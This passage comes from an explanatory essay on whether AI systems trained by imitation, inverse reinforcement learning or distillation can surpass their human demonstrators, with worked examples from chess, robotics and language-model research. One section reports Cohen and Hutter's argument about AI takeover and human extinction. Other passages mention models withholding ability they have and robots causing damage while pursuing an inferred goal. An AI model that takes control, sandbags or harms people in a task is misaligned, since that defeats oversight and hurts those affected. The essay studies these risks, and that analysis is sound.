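Adding the vector produced large gains in games that began with 20 random moves, but little gain in games with a normal start. Karvonen suggests that the models treated a random opening as evidence of weak players and predicted weak moves to match. If so, the models had ability that they did not show when predicting accurately, and adding the vector made them use some of it.

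Programming is a similar case. OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a language model trained on computer code, reported that subtle bugs in the prompt led the model to write worse code than it was capable of, and that the effect grew with model size. This is expected of a predictor, since a file that already contains bugs is likely to contain more. A better predictor should be better at detecting the bugs and continuing in the same style.

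### Asking for more than anyone has shown

None of these chess models played better than the players it learned from. The average rating in Karvonen's training games was 1,690, which was higher than his models could play, so adding the skill vector only brought them closer to those players' level. Adding too much of it made them produce illegal moves and random characters.

It is easy enough to write down a request for a higher level. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a chess model that receives both players' ratings before the moves. It represents a rating $k$ as a blend of two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong:

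$$e_k=\gamma\,e_{\text{weak}}+(1-\gamma)\,e_{\text{strong}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

A rating of 500 gives the weak vector and 3000 gives the strong one. We can also enter 3500, which makes $\gamma$ −0.2 and the blend 1.2 times the strong vector minus 0.2 times the weak one. But if no player in the data had a rating of 3500, training never corrected the model's moves for that input. The model might play like a 3000-rated player, a little better, or much worse. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which, because it leaves the conditional probability undefined when the condition has probability zero.

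Sometimes the data contain the parts of a better performance but not the whole. Suppose two people walk to a station through the same square. One takes 5 minutes to reach the square and another 20 to reach the station, while the other takes 15 minutes and then 5. Combining the faster halves would give a 10-minute walk, but the fastest walk in the data took 20. A Decision Transformer asked for a 10-minute walk has no complete example to follow. Combining parts of different attempts is called trajectory stitching, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls difficulty with this the method's "central limitation". Later variants such as QDT and Elastic DT try to address it. Even perfect stitching would only combine pieces that somebody had already performed.

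An ambitious request can lead a text predictor to produce flawed work. Suppose that a thousand web pages announce a proof of a famous open problem and that one of the proofs is correct. A predictor that has read only the announcement should expect a flawed proof 99.9% of the time. In the preprint *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to a related argument, in which a model starts treating its own output as a story about a superintelligent AI. They answer that a human author of such a story would not know how to take over the world and could at best outline the strategy. A model that imitates the author would write a similar outline.

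Unlike a claim of genius, which is easy to fake, a real hash in a prompt can be continued correctly only with a password that produces it, so the model has to find one. Shlomi made the same point about text that lists the outputs of electronic circuits before their inputs. A perfect predictor of such text could solve an enormous range of hard problems, but he thought that actual training methods and model designs would almost certainly never produce one. This seems to be the main difficulty with getting superhuman ability from a predictor. The prompts that require such ability are the ones a model is least likely to learn to continue correctly, and the prompts it handles easily can usually be satisfied by something a person might have written.

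### Whether a good imitator would stay within human behaviour

Cohen and Hutter mainly argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept extinction. A system that took control and accepted extinction would be easy to tell apart from a person, so it would be a very poor imitation, and an advanced system should imitate well.

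They also answer the worry that a good predictor of people must contain some goal-directed reasoning, which might pursue its own ends. In their view, a model needs only the kind of planning that people do, which is "a bit lazy, pretty high quality". Reasoning that used every resource to reach a goal would be useless for predicting anyone. They add that a model can work out a plan without carrying it out. For example, it can predict how someone would order computer parts by email without sending the email.

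In an online discussion of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, a commenter named Matthew objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to. History therefore gives no evidence of what people would do with that ability, and an imitator that had it would have no human behaviour to copy. Matthew agreed that imitation is probably safe, but only because he doubted that it would make a system that powerful. Another participant replied that the vast majority of people would still not want extinction, which would kill their families and friends. That seems right, but it is a guess about human motives in a situation nobody has faced, and it applies less to tyranny than to extinction.

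Matthew's objection has more force if Yudkowsky is right. An imitator limited to human ability would mostly stay in situations that people have been in, where the data show how they behaved. An imitator that could do much more than people would reach situations missing from the data, and its behaviour there would depend on how it generalised. Cohen and Hutter do address several ways generalisation might go wrong. One, suggested by the AI researcher David Krueger, is that a model might learn to achieve a goal optimally because that is a simpler idea than achieving it as a human would. They reply that a model has to fit the whole dataset, and that a theory in which people act like humans in most contexts and like perfect optimisers in a few would be oddly complicated.

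The argument also covers only systems that purely imitate. Cohen and Hutter contrast these with agents trained to be as competent as possible, which they consider dangerous. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that all the leading language models are a mixed type, trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty (based on the KL divergence) for moving too far from a base model that only predicts text. They argue that this penalty does not reliably control an advanced system when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* remarked that by 2024 the abilities of a model trained only to predict human text had become an academic question, because developers were already adding so many other kinds of training.

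## Reasoning and learning that leave no written trace

A published proof contains the steps that worked. Its author may have spent months on approaches that failed, but almost none of that work gets into print. A sense of which approaches tend to fail is a large part of mathematical skill, so a language model trained on finished proofs may learn what a proof looks like without learning how to find one.

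A complete record of an author's thoughts would still leave out how the author changed. Someone who works on a problem for a year acquires concepts that make new thoughts possible. Researchers have had some success in filling in the thoughts missing from written text, but they disagree about whether imitation could ever reproduce a year of learning.

### Thoughts as a hidden variable

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind mathematical web pages and train a model on it. They treat the thought behind a passage as a hidden variable, meaning something that affects the data but doesn't appear in them. Write $X$ for the passage and $Z$ for the thought. The probability of the passage is then a sum over all the thoughts that could have led to it:

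$$p(X)=\sum_Z p(Z)\,p(X\mid Z)$$

In one puzzle from the paper, two consecutive perfect squares differ by 35, and the task is to find the greater one, which is 324 (18 squared). Suppose that 30% of the thoughts someone might have about this puzzle contain the right algebra and make the answer 324 95% likely, while the other 70% don't help and make it 2% likely. The probability of 324 is then $0.3\times0.95+0.7\times0.02$, or about 30%. By Bayes' rule, reading the answer 324 raises the probability that the writer had the right algebra in mind from 30% to 95%.

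Nobody can list every possible thought, so Ruan and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write plausible ones:

1. They split each web page into chunks of about eight sentences on average.
2. For each chunk, GPT-4o-mini received the chunk and the three before it, and wrote out the background knowledge and reasoning that the author had left unsaid.
3. A smaller model trained on the text and the thoughts together by ordinary next-word prediction. Half the time the thought came before its chunk, so that the model learned to think first and then write. The rest of the time it came afterwards, so that the model learned to infer a thought from a text.

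One web page, for example, tells readers to centre their data before a statistical analysis but hardly explains why. The added thought is that uncentred data would distort the variances the analysis depends on.

The smaller model was TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters. Ruan and colleagues trained it on 480 million tokens of web pages and about 1.1 billion tokens of thoughts, and compared it with copies trained on other data. Each model had a training budget of 8 billion tokens, including repeats.

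| Training data | MATH (competition problems) | GSM8K (school word problems) |
|---|---|---|
| The original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of pages without repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The original pages with thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 5.7% to 25.4%, is measured against a weak baseline, a model that rereads the same pages about 16 times. The thoughts also more than doubled the scores of the model with 8 billion tokens of fresh pages, which is more impressive. However, GPT-4o-mini is much stronger than TinyLlama and was adding its own knowledge of mathematics to the pages, so some of the gain must come from imitating it. The table doesn't show how much.

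### A model that writes its own thoughts

Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model can only be as good as the thoughts it receives. They therefore had TinyLlama write its own, after a start on 240 million tokens of pages with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini. For each chunk of a separate collection of 1.92 billion tokens, the model wrote four candidate thoughts. Each candidate received a weight:

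$$w=\frac{p(Z)\,p(X\mid Z)}{q(Z\mid X)}$$

The numerator is large for a thought that is plausible in itself and makes the passage likely. The denominator is the probability that the model proposes the thought after reading the passage. Dividing by it keeps the method from favoring a thought just because the model proposes it often. The probabilities in this example are unrealistically large to keep the arithmetic simple. The first thought has $p(Z)=0.02$, makes the passage 50% likely and has a 10% chance of being proposed, so its weight is 0.1. The second has $p(Z)=0.03$, makes the passage 10% likely and has a 15% chance of being proposed, so its weight is 0.02. The method picks one at random in proportion to the weights, so it picks the first thought five times out of six.

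The researchers then trained a fresh copy of TinyLlama on the pages with the chosen thoughts, used that copy to write better thoughts, and repeated the cycle. The model's predictions of new mathematical text improved for four rounds. Its MATH score improved for three and then levelled off, although the fourth round still helped if the model was first trained on some MATH problems. The model beat others trained on the raw pages alone, even when their training used the same amount of computation. Choosing from more candidate thoughts also helped, up to the maximum of eight tested. Its GSM8K score fell from round to round when it was given only a few worked examples, possibly because training on so much mathematical text had made it worse at handling ordinary language.

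This is bootstrapping. The improvement comes from spending extra computation on each passage and using the human text as a check, so that thoughts that lead to the author's actual words get larger weights. But the weights depend on agreement with the author, whether or not the author was right. If a pupil writes that 52 minus 38 is 26, a thought that contains the pupil's faulty rule will probably get a larger weight than one with correct arithmetic. It is also hard to tell how far the model could have got without a stronger teacher, because it started with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini.

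In Quiet-STaR (2024), Zelikman and colleagues had already trained a model to think between the words of ordinary text, using reinforcement learning to favour thoughts that helped it predict what came next. Ruan and colleagues focused more on learning as much as possible from limited text. They chose their method partly because it is simpler and lets many computers write thoughts at once. They also describe a 2025 model by Geiping and colleagues that applies the same layers repeatedly to web text, so that any extra reasoning happens in its internal activity and never becomes words.

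### Useful thoughts and real ones

These reconstructed thoughts are probably not what the writers of the original passages were thinking. Ruan and colleagues themselves call GPT-4o-mini's thoughts a proxy for human ones. The model's thoughts are tidy explanations with no dead ends, and they spell out background that an expert would hardly think about. GPT-4o-mini could also see the passage it was explaining, while the writer had to come up with it.

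Information theory limits how often anyone could recover the real thoughts. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, prove a bound on how well any system can infer what a speaker meant from the words alone, however much text it has learned from. The same mathematics applies to a writer's thoughts. If $M$ is the thought, $|\mathcal M|$ the number of possible thoughts and $U$ the text, the probability $p$ of guessing the thought correctly satisfies

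$$p\le 1-\frac{H(M\mid U)-H_2(p)}{\log(|\mathcal M|-1)}$$

Here $H(M\mid U)$ is the uncertainty about the thought that remains after reading the text, and $H_2(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. If a line in a proof could have come from any of four equally likely trains of thought, only $p = 25\%$ satisfies the bound. More proofs of the same kind would not change this. Cheng and Cotterell separate the uncertainty that context could remove from the uncertainty that would still remain. For a proof, the context might include the author's drafts or a recording of a conversation at the blackboard.

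A wrong guess about the author's thoughts doesn't matter much if the guessed thought works just as well. But some guessed thoughts explain a passage without helping with the next problem. Suppose a solution to the puzzle about squares begins "consider 17 and 18". The author may have found 17 by solving $2n+1=35$, while a reconstructed thought might only check that 324 minus 289 is 35. A model that learned only to check would be stuck when asked for consecutive squares that differ by 53. The weights in the bootstrapping method partly guard against this, because a thought that starts from 17 and 18 for no reason is implausible and has a low $p(Z)$. GPT-4o-mini's thoughts went into the training data without this weighting.

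### Copying answers and copying reasoning

When the source is another language model, developers can often record its reasoning as well as its answers, but in 2023 most copied only the answers. Many trained small open models on ChatGPT's output, and some claimed that their models nearly matched its performance.

For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, most of them from conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and academic subjects, the models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. They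 had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

Copying answers worked much better for a narrow task than for broad ability. A model trained on about 6,000 of ChatGPT's question-and-answer pairs about facts from Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. A larger base model improved broad ability far more than additional answers did.

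Copying reasoning seemed to work much better. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on text written by its R1 model, including R1's long reasoning before each answer, and reported large gains in mathematics and programming. R1 itself had learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In the terms used for human sources, R1's written reasoning expressed competence that its answers alone would have left unexpressed. A student model could learn the steps one at a time instead of having to jump from the question to the answer.

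But DeepSeek's students differed from the ChatGPT imitators in other ways too. They started from newer and stronger base models, and DeepSeek mostly kept reasoning that had reached a correct answer. They also focused on mathematics and programming, and the Wikipedia questions show that a narrow focus can help even when a model copies only answers. So we can't determine from these two results how much of the improvement came from the reasoning.

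The paraphrases in the experiment by Ruan and colleagues provide a better comparison. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same web pages with and without detailed reasoning, and the same small model was trained on similar amounts of each version. Adding the reasoning raised the small model's MATH score from 11.1% to 19.4%, so models do seem to learn more from a source when more of its reasoning is written out. The comparison still somewhat favours the version with reasoning, because the models had to write out their steps in the test, and the one trained on that version had seen many more examples of this.

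A record of actions can help in a similar way. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that could not complete any chain of three or more tasks in an email application, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. After training on a stronger agent's successful attempts, it completed 40% of the three-step chains and 6.7% of the ten-step ones. The experiment didn't include a model trained only on the final results, so it doesn't measure how much the intermediate steps contributed.

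Most human text is more like ChatGPT's answers than R1's reasoning. People could write out more of their reasoning, but experts leave steps out even when asked to explain everything, and some of their skill may be tacit.

### Imitating someone who is learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that imitation cannot teach a system to learn as people do over months. One of his examples is a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning. It starts with random moves and improves over a million steps as training changes its parameters. Suppose a transformer, the design behind most language models, learns to predict the program's moves from a record of this whole history, then plays the game with its own parameters frozen. Byrnes thinks the transformer could imitate the program at a given stage, but would not keep improving over the next ten million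 moves as the program would.

His reason is that the program improves by changing its parameters, while the transformer's parameters are now fixed. To keep up, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of parameter updates using only the temporary activity with which it chooses a move. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this by searching through all possible programs until it found the one that was learning. A real transformer is limited to what its layers can compute. He thinks the only practical way to find out what millions of updates would produce is to carry them out, which means running the learning program rather than imitating it.

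Byrnes draws the same conclusion about people. He thinks language models are good at imitating someone as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying an area of mathematics. But he thinks they can't imitate the month of learning itself, at least not in a way that would extend to someone spending years on a field missing from the training data. He accepts that a fixed model can reproduce a few steps of learning, so the argument doesn't apply to what a person picks up in a minute.

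In a related debate, Byrnes proposed a test with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. A transformer would study every stage of AlphaZero's progress up to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then try to reach 3500 without any change to its parameters. Byrnes was confident that the transformer would fail. His opponent thought that a future imitator could succeed if it played about as many games as AlphaZero had. But the opponent also had in mind a system that might update its parameters as it played, so they disagreed partly about what counts as imitation.

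Some researchers have trained transformers on the histories of learning programs and reported that the transformers learned how to learn. Byrnes objects that if a history shows the program discovering a winning strategy, the transformer can just use that strategy. A better test would end the histories well before the program reached its best performance, then check whether the transformer went on to beat everything it had seen. One commenter offered a published graph as a counterexample, then agreed that he had misread it. Another reported an informal experiment with a different kind of network, trained on 50-step histories of a simple program that chooses between options with unknown rewards. The network kept learning successfully until step 100. But the program only has to track how often it has tried each option and how much reward each has given. That little information fits easily into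 a network's temporary activity, whereas what a mathematician learns in a year probably does not.

Another critic said that Byrnes was blaming imitation for a limit of transformers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of dependent steps for each word, however it was trained. Byrnes says that his argument also covers models trained by reinforcement learning, once their parameters are frozen. Developers could therefore avoid the limit he describes by continuing to update a model's parameters, as long as they had something useful to train it on.

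### Whether notes can carry new concepts

Language models can also write notes and read them later, which might make up for their fixed parameters. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment about a language model whose training data contain no linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices and vectors) and nothing that depends on it. Its users put several linear algebra textbooks into its prompt and ask difficult questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, though he says nobody has tried this.

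He thinks the difficulty is that the concepts depend on one another. A sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. The model has to make sense of all this in one pass through its layers before it can write a useful word. It then starts again with the same parameters for the next word. A human student would also find the textbook baffling on the first day, but after a few weeks her brain would have changed and she would understand sentences that had meant nothing to her.

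A commenter replied that writing removes the limit on the number of steps. The model can write down what it works out in its last layers, and its first layers can take that text as input when it produces the next word. A model might explain matrices in terms it already understands, then use that explanation to tackle eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that suit it, and to try another when one doesn't help. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thought further scaling might change this. He also doubted that automating AI research would require inventing anything as large as linear algebra, since the field's basic concepts already exist.

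Byrnes answered that the notes only add more pages to the textbook. If no textbook can explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a reader who knows no linear algebra, then adding the model's own notes won't help, and neither would adding the working notes of the mathematicians who invented the subject. He compared this to a student who sends her finished notes back in time to herself. Her earlier self would still need weeks to learn what they meant.

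They disagree mainly about how much a good explanation can shorten the reasoning needed to understand an idea. Suppose that understanding eigenvectors from scratch takes 300 dependent steps and that the model can perform 100 per pass. The model could finish in one more pass if its notes stated the result of the first 200 steps in familiar terms. If it had to work out those terms again, the notes would save nothing. Notes can work for procedures such as multiplying two large numbers, which anyone can do on paper by following rules one line at a time. Byrnes grants that a model could in principle carry out any computation by writing down the steps, but says it could do so without understanding what it was computing. That leaves open whether a model could invent a useful new concept this way in a reasonable amount of time.

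### Experiments with models that keep notes

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight ways for a model to learn from experience, mostly using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Two of them store what the model learns as text and leave its parameters unchanged. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, while ACE keeps a "playbook" of advice that it edits gradually. Other methods change the parameters.

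On the email tasks, a 32-billion-parameter model completed 32.4% of three-step chains without the playbook and 46.5% with it, so written advice can carry useful experience from one attempt to another. But the model already knew what an email and a label were, so the advice didn't have to teach it an unfamiliar concept.

Written instructions did worse when the subject changed. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on using software tools, then on questions about company finances, then on biology. With GEPA, its accuracy on the financial questions rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly all the way back after the biology stage. Only one method finished at or above the model's original score in all three subjects, and it changed the parameters while keeping the model close to its previous version. This gives Byrnes some support, although GEPA may have forgotten only because it kept rewriting a single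 set of instructions, and keeping a separate set for each subject might have prevented the loss.

Changing the parameters did not always work either. When the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia, the method that had done best across the three subjects damaged its knowledge of unchanged facts, lowering its score on them from about 0.30 to 0.15 (out of 1). With GEPA, that score fell only from 0.32 to 0.26, and the model learned the changed facts better than with any other method.

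A task with company reports comes closer to the gradual learning that Byrnes has in mind. The model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days, training on one year of reports at a time from 2015 to 2020. Each report contains only a faint signal, so the model had to learn from many of them. The two note-keeping methods got worse at predicting future years, while the method that stayed close to the model's previous version improved from near 50% to about 62%. That gain is uncertain, because fewer future years remained to test as training went on. Reinforcement learning, which also changes the parameters, got worse too, apparently because share prices were such a noisy reward.

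## Inferring what a demonstrator was trying to do

The ceiling argument might not apply to a learner that infers what people were trying to do and then does it better. Suppose a person uses a joystick to move a robot arm to a cup 3 units to the right and 4 units forward, and the joystick moves the arm along only one axis at a time. The person moves it 3 units and then 4, so a robot that copies these movements travels 7 units. A robot that can move in any direction, and infers that the person wanted to reach the cup, travels $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ units along the diagonal.

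Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the goal that a demonstrator's behaviour was meant to serve, in the form of a reward. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Once a system has inferred the reward, it can use ordinary reinforcement learning to find whatever behaviour earns the most of it.

But suppose a vase stands on the diagonal. The person may have gone around it on purpose, or may not have cared about it and gone around only because the joystick didn't allow any other path. The path would be the same either way, so the robot can't determine the reason from the recording. If the robot loses 1 point for each unit of travel and 50 for breaking the vase, the diagonal saves 2 points and is worth taking only if the chance of breaking the vase is below 4%.

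### Ranked demonstrations

Early methods of inverse reinforcement learning were poor at outperforming people. They usually searched for a reward that made the demonstrations seem close to optimal, so a poor demonstration led to a reward that favoured poor behaviour. Even a reward of zero for everything meets this criterion, because it makes any behaviour optimal.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, looked instead for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their method, T-REX, takes a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network gives each state $s$ a reward $\hat r(s)$, and the total for a demonstration $\tau$ is the sum over its states. Training adjusts the network so that the better of two demonstrations, $\tau_j$, gets a higher total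 than the worse one, $\tau_i$. The probability that the network assigns to the correct order is

$$P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}$$

If the totals are 3 and 5, this probability is 88%. A reward of zero everywhere gives 50% for every pair, so it fits the rankings badly and training moves away from it. A reinforcement learner then maximises the learned reward without more help from people.

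In the first tests, simulated robots had to run forward as fast as possible. The demonstrations came from a program at about 100 stages of its training, and for one robot T-REX learned from as few as 9 runs, the worst of the set. Across these tasks and a set of Atari games, T-REX often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration it had seen. It needed a record only of the states the demonstrator reached, not of the actions that led to them.

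The result was striking, but the robot tests were easier than learning from people because the demonstrators were programs and Brown and colleagues ranked the runs by their true scores. They report that the method also tolerates errors in the ranking. Extrapolation also depends on the pattern continuing beyond the data. If people rank soups with 1, 2 and 3 grams of salt from worst to best, a reward that rises with the amount of salt fits the ranking, but it gives a soup with 30 grams an even higher score.

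Rankings wouldn't help with the joystick, because every direct run to the cup is 7 units long. The person is doing as well as the controls allow, so there is no better run to learn from.

### Demonstrators held back by their controls

Li, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, studied this kind of demonstrator, who is competent but can't use all of the robot's abilities. They defined the reward on states alone, so the robot got no reward for copying the person's movements.

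The method starts with a network $f$ that estimates how close a state is to the goal. On the person's recordings, it learns to output $\delta^{k}$ for a state $k$ steps before the end, where $\delta$ is a number slightly below 1. With $\delta=0.95$, the goal scores 1, a state 16 steps away scores 0.44 and a state 32 steps away scores 0.19. The reward for a step is the increase in this score:

$$r_t=f(s_{t+1})-f(s_t)$$

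These rewards add up to the same total for any route between the same two states. The preference for a shorter route must therefore come from something else, such as discounting, which gives earlier rewards more weight.

The difficulty is that the person never visited the diagonal, so the recordings give no scores for it. An older version of the method trained the network to give states from the robot's own attempts a score of zero, which discouraged the robot from trying new routes. Li and colleagues fill in the missing scores in three steps:

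1. They run the network several times on each state with random parts of it switched off. If the outputs vary no more than they do for the person's own states, the state counts as familiar.
2. They look for stretches of the robot's attempts that begin and end in familiar states, and spread the progress evenly over the states in between.
3. They ignore these estimates early in training and phase them in gradually. Without this precaution, the robot trusted bad estimates and failed to learn a picking task.

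For a stretch of $T$ steps that starts at an estimated distance $\rho_{\text{start}}$ from the goal and ends at $\rho_{\text{end}}$, the score after $t$ steps is

$$\hat f_t=\delta^{\,\rho_{\text{start}}+\frac{t}{T}(\rho_{\text{end}}-\rho_{\text{start}})}$$

Suppose the robot leaves a familiar state that is 32 steps from the goal by the person's route, and reaches the goal in 24 steps by a new route. Under the formula, the state halfway along the new route counts as 16 steps from the goal and scores 0.44 rather than zero. Each step of the new route counts as a third more progress than a step of the old one.

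One test used a grid where the demonstrator could move in four directions and the learner in eight. The only demonstration took 32 steps, and the shortest possible route was 24. The learner averaged 25.2 steps, while none of the comparison methods beat the demonstrator. In a simulated maze, where the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the available acceleration, demonstrations averaged 264 steps and the new method needed about 100. The older version needed 113, so most of the gain came from rewarding progress rather than from scoring unfamiliar states. Behavioural cloning reached the goal in only 12% of attempts.

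The test on a real robot arm closely resembles the joystick example. People used a game controller to give commands along one axis at a time in a simulation, and the trained policies then had to pick up a cube with the real arm. Behavioural cloning took 100 seconds and the new method took 12, which is about 8 times as fast, though the paper reports 10 times. Li and colleagues give 11 seconds in the abstract on the conference's website. The other methods had failed to learn the task in simulation. Playing the copied movements faster might also have gained some of the speed, but none of the comparisons tested this.

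The method needs a task with a clear end state, because it measures only progress towards that state. It also treats the person's detours as accidents of the controls. Li and colleagues' assumption is sensible for picking up a cube on an empty surface, but it could lead to damage in a kitchen. If the diagonal passed through a vase, the method would still score it as good progress, unless the breakage made the final state look unfamiliar.

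### When nobody can perform the task

Some tasks are so hard to do by remote control that there is hardly any successful behaviour to learn from. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) uses three such tasks for a two-armed robot: carrying a plate of eight small tomatoes to a raised surface, passing a marker from one gripper to the other and standing it upright, and pouring from a wine bottle into a glass. Operators with virtual-reality controllers succeeded once in 30 attempts. But people can much more easily describe what goes wrong, such as the plate tilting or the marker toppling when the gripper lets go.

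The GLIDE system uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs. The agent receives a description of the task and the code that controls the robot. It predicts likely failures and writes "guardrails", a program that adjusts each of the operator's commands before the robot carries it out. The operator then makes ten attempts. The agent studies the videos and logged movements, works out why attempts failed and revises the program. It did this twice for each task, without anyone writing a diagnosis for it. For comparison, a human expert separately wrote guardrails for the same tasks.

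| Condition (ten attempts each) | Tomato plate | Marker | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator without help | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Operator with the human expert's guardrails | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Operator with the agent's first guardrails | 60% | 70% | 0% |
| Operator with the agent's best guardrails | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Trained policy with the agent's best guardrails | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| The same policy without them | 0% | 40% | 40% |

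For the plate, the expert's program kept the two grippers level, the right distance apart and at a steady angle. The agent did this too, but it also controlled the two arms as a unit by moving the point midway between them. It let that point move about four times as fast sideways as up or down, and it made both grippers open and close together.

For the marker, the expert had blocked movements that would tilt it. The agent's recordings showed that many attempts got the marker upright and then knocked it over while letting go, so the agent added a release phase, in which the gripper holds still for about half a second as it opens and then rises slightly before moving away. The agent also found that its first program slowed the operator down too much, and relaxed those limits.

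In the wine task, the agent's first program had the wrong direction as up and blocked the wrist movements needed to pick things up. After fixing this, the agent found that operators turned their wrists by about 103 degrees while the bottle stopped at 88. It programmed the robot to exaggerate the tilt once a pour had begun and to guide the mouth of the bottle towards a point above the glass. The expert had instead let only one arm move at a time.

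The improvement over unaided operators is large, but the advantage over the expert is less certain. The difference between the agent's nine successes out of ten and the expert's six could easily be chance. Song and colleagues also used these same success rates to choose the best of the agent's three versions, which makes that version look somewhat better than it is. The agent could learn from recordings of its failures, while the expert's program appears in only one version. On the plate task, the agent's first version already did better than the expert's, 60% to 20%. Its later revisions may not have helped on that task, since the average number of tomatoes left on the plate fell from 7.4 to 6.7.

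GLIDE uses imitation and doesn't infer a reward. The policies in the table learned from the commands the robot carried out, after the guardrails had adjusted them. They therefore imitated a person and a program working together, much like the person with AI assistants in Arbital's bootstrapping proposal. The policies did about as well as this pair on the plate task and worse on the other two, as expected from the ceiling argument, but far better than a person alone. They also needed the guardrails while acting. Policies trained on the unaided operators' attempts never succeeded without guardrails, and with them had success rates of only 20%, 20% and 0% on the three tasks.

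### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal a goal

The ambiguity about the vase is a small case of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward $R$, which stands for what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, limits and biases. Observers see only the resulting policy,

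$$\pi=p(R)$$

For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is. The joystick path, for example, fits all of these explanations:

| What the person wants | How the person acts | What a capable robot with the same goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| To reach the cup quickly | As well as the joystick allows | Travel 5 units on the diagonal |
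| To reach the cup quickly and spare the vase | As well as the joystick allows | Curve round the vase, travelling a little over 5 units |
| To make exactly these movements | Perfectly | Travel the same 7 units |
| To stay away from the cup | As badly as possible | Move away from the cup |
| Nothing | By making these movements whatever the goal | Anything at all |

More recordings would not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, and different explanations of the person's behaviour still fit equally well. A poor guess can also lead to a large loss, because whatever the learner does, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward consistent with the behaviour.

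Armstrong and Mindermann find that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the last three, even though they seem silly. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. "The person wants to do exactly what they did" needs almost nothing else, so it is close to the shortest explanation possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner, so that the planner pursues the opposite of the reward it is given, adds only a few symbols, so simplicity can't distinguish a person who wants the cup from one who wants to avoid it and is terrible at avoiding it.

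A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to say where and by how much the person's behaviour departs from their goals. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language.

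A learner therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or how they fall short. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and point out that people must share some of them because they often agree about what someone else was trying to do. A common assumption in machine learning is that people choose better actions more often and make random errors. It fails when errors are systematic. A learner that watches a chess player make the same mistake in every game will conclude that the player likes the resulting position. The learner would also misread someone who deliberately worked below their ability.

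The successful experiments with robots don't contradict this result, because their designers supplied the assumptions. Li and colleagues assumed that only progress towards the end state matters, while Brown and colleagues assumed that the ranking they used reflected the true goal. In the joystick example, anyone who examines the joystick can see that it doesn't allow diagonal movement. This fact about the planner rules out the idea that the person freely chose to travel 7 units, but it provides no information about the vase.

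### How far to depart from what people showed

How far a system should trust an inferred goal depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano distinguishes two ways to learn from an expert. A liberal learner tries to find the expert's actual goals and pursue them, even if it ends up acting very differently. It needs a view of which goals are plausible, a model of the expert's limits, and a way to weigh the goals that remain possible. A conservative learner tries to do at least as well as the expert according to *every* preference in some large class. If $J_R$ is the total reward under preference $R$, and $\mathcal C$ is the class, its policy $\hat\pi$ has to satisfy

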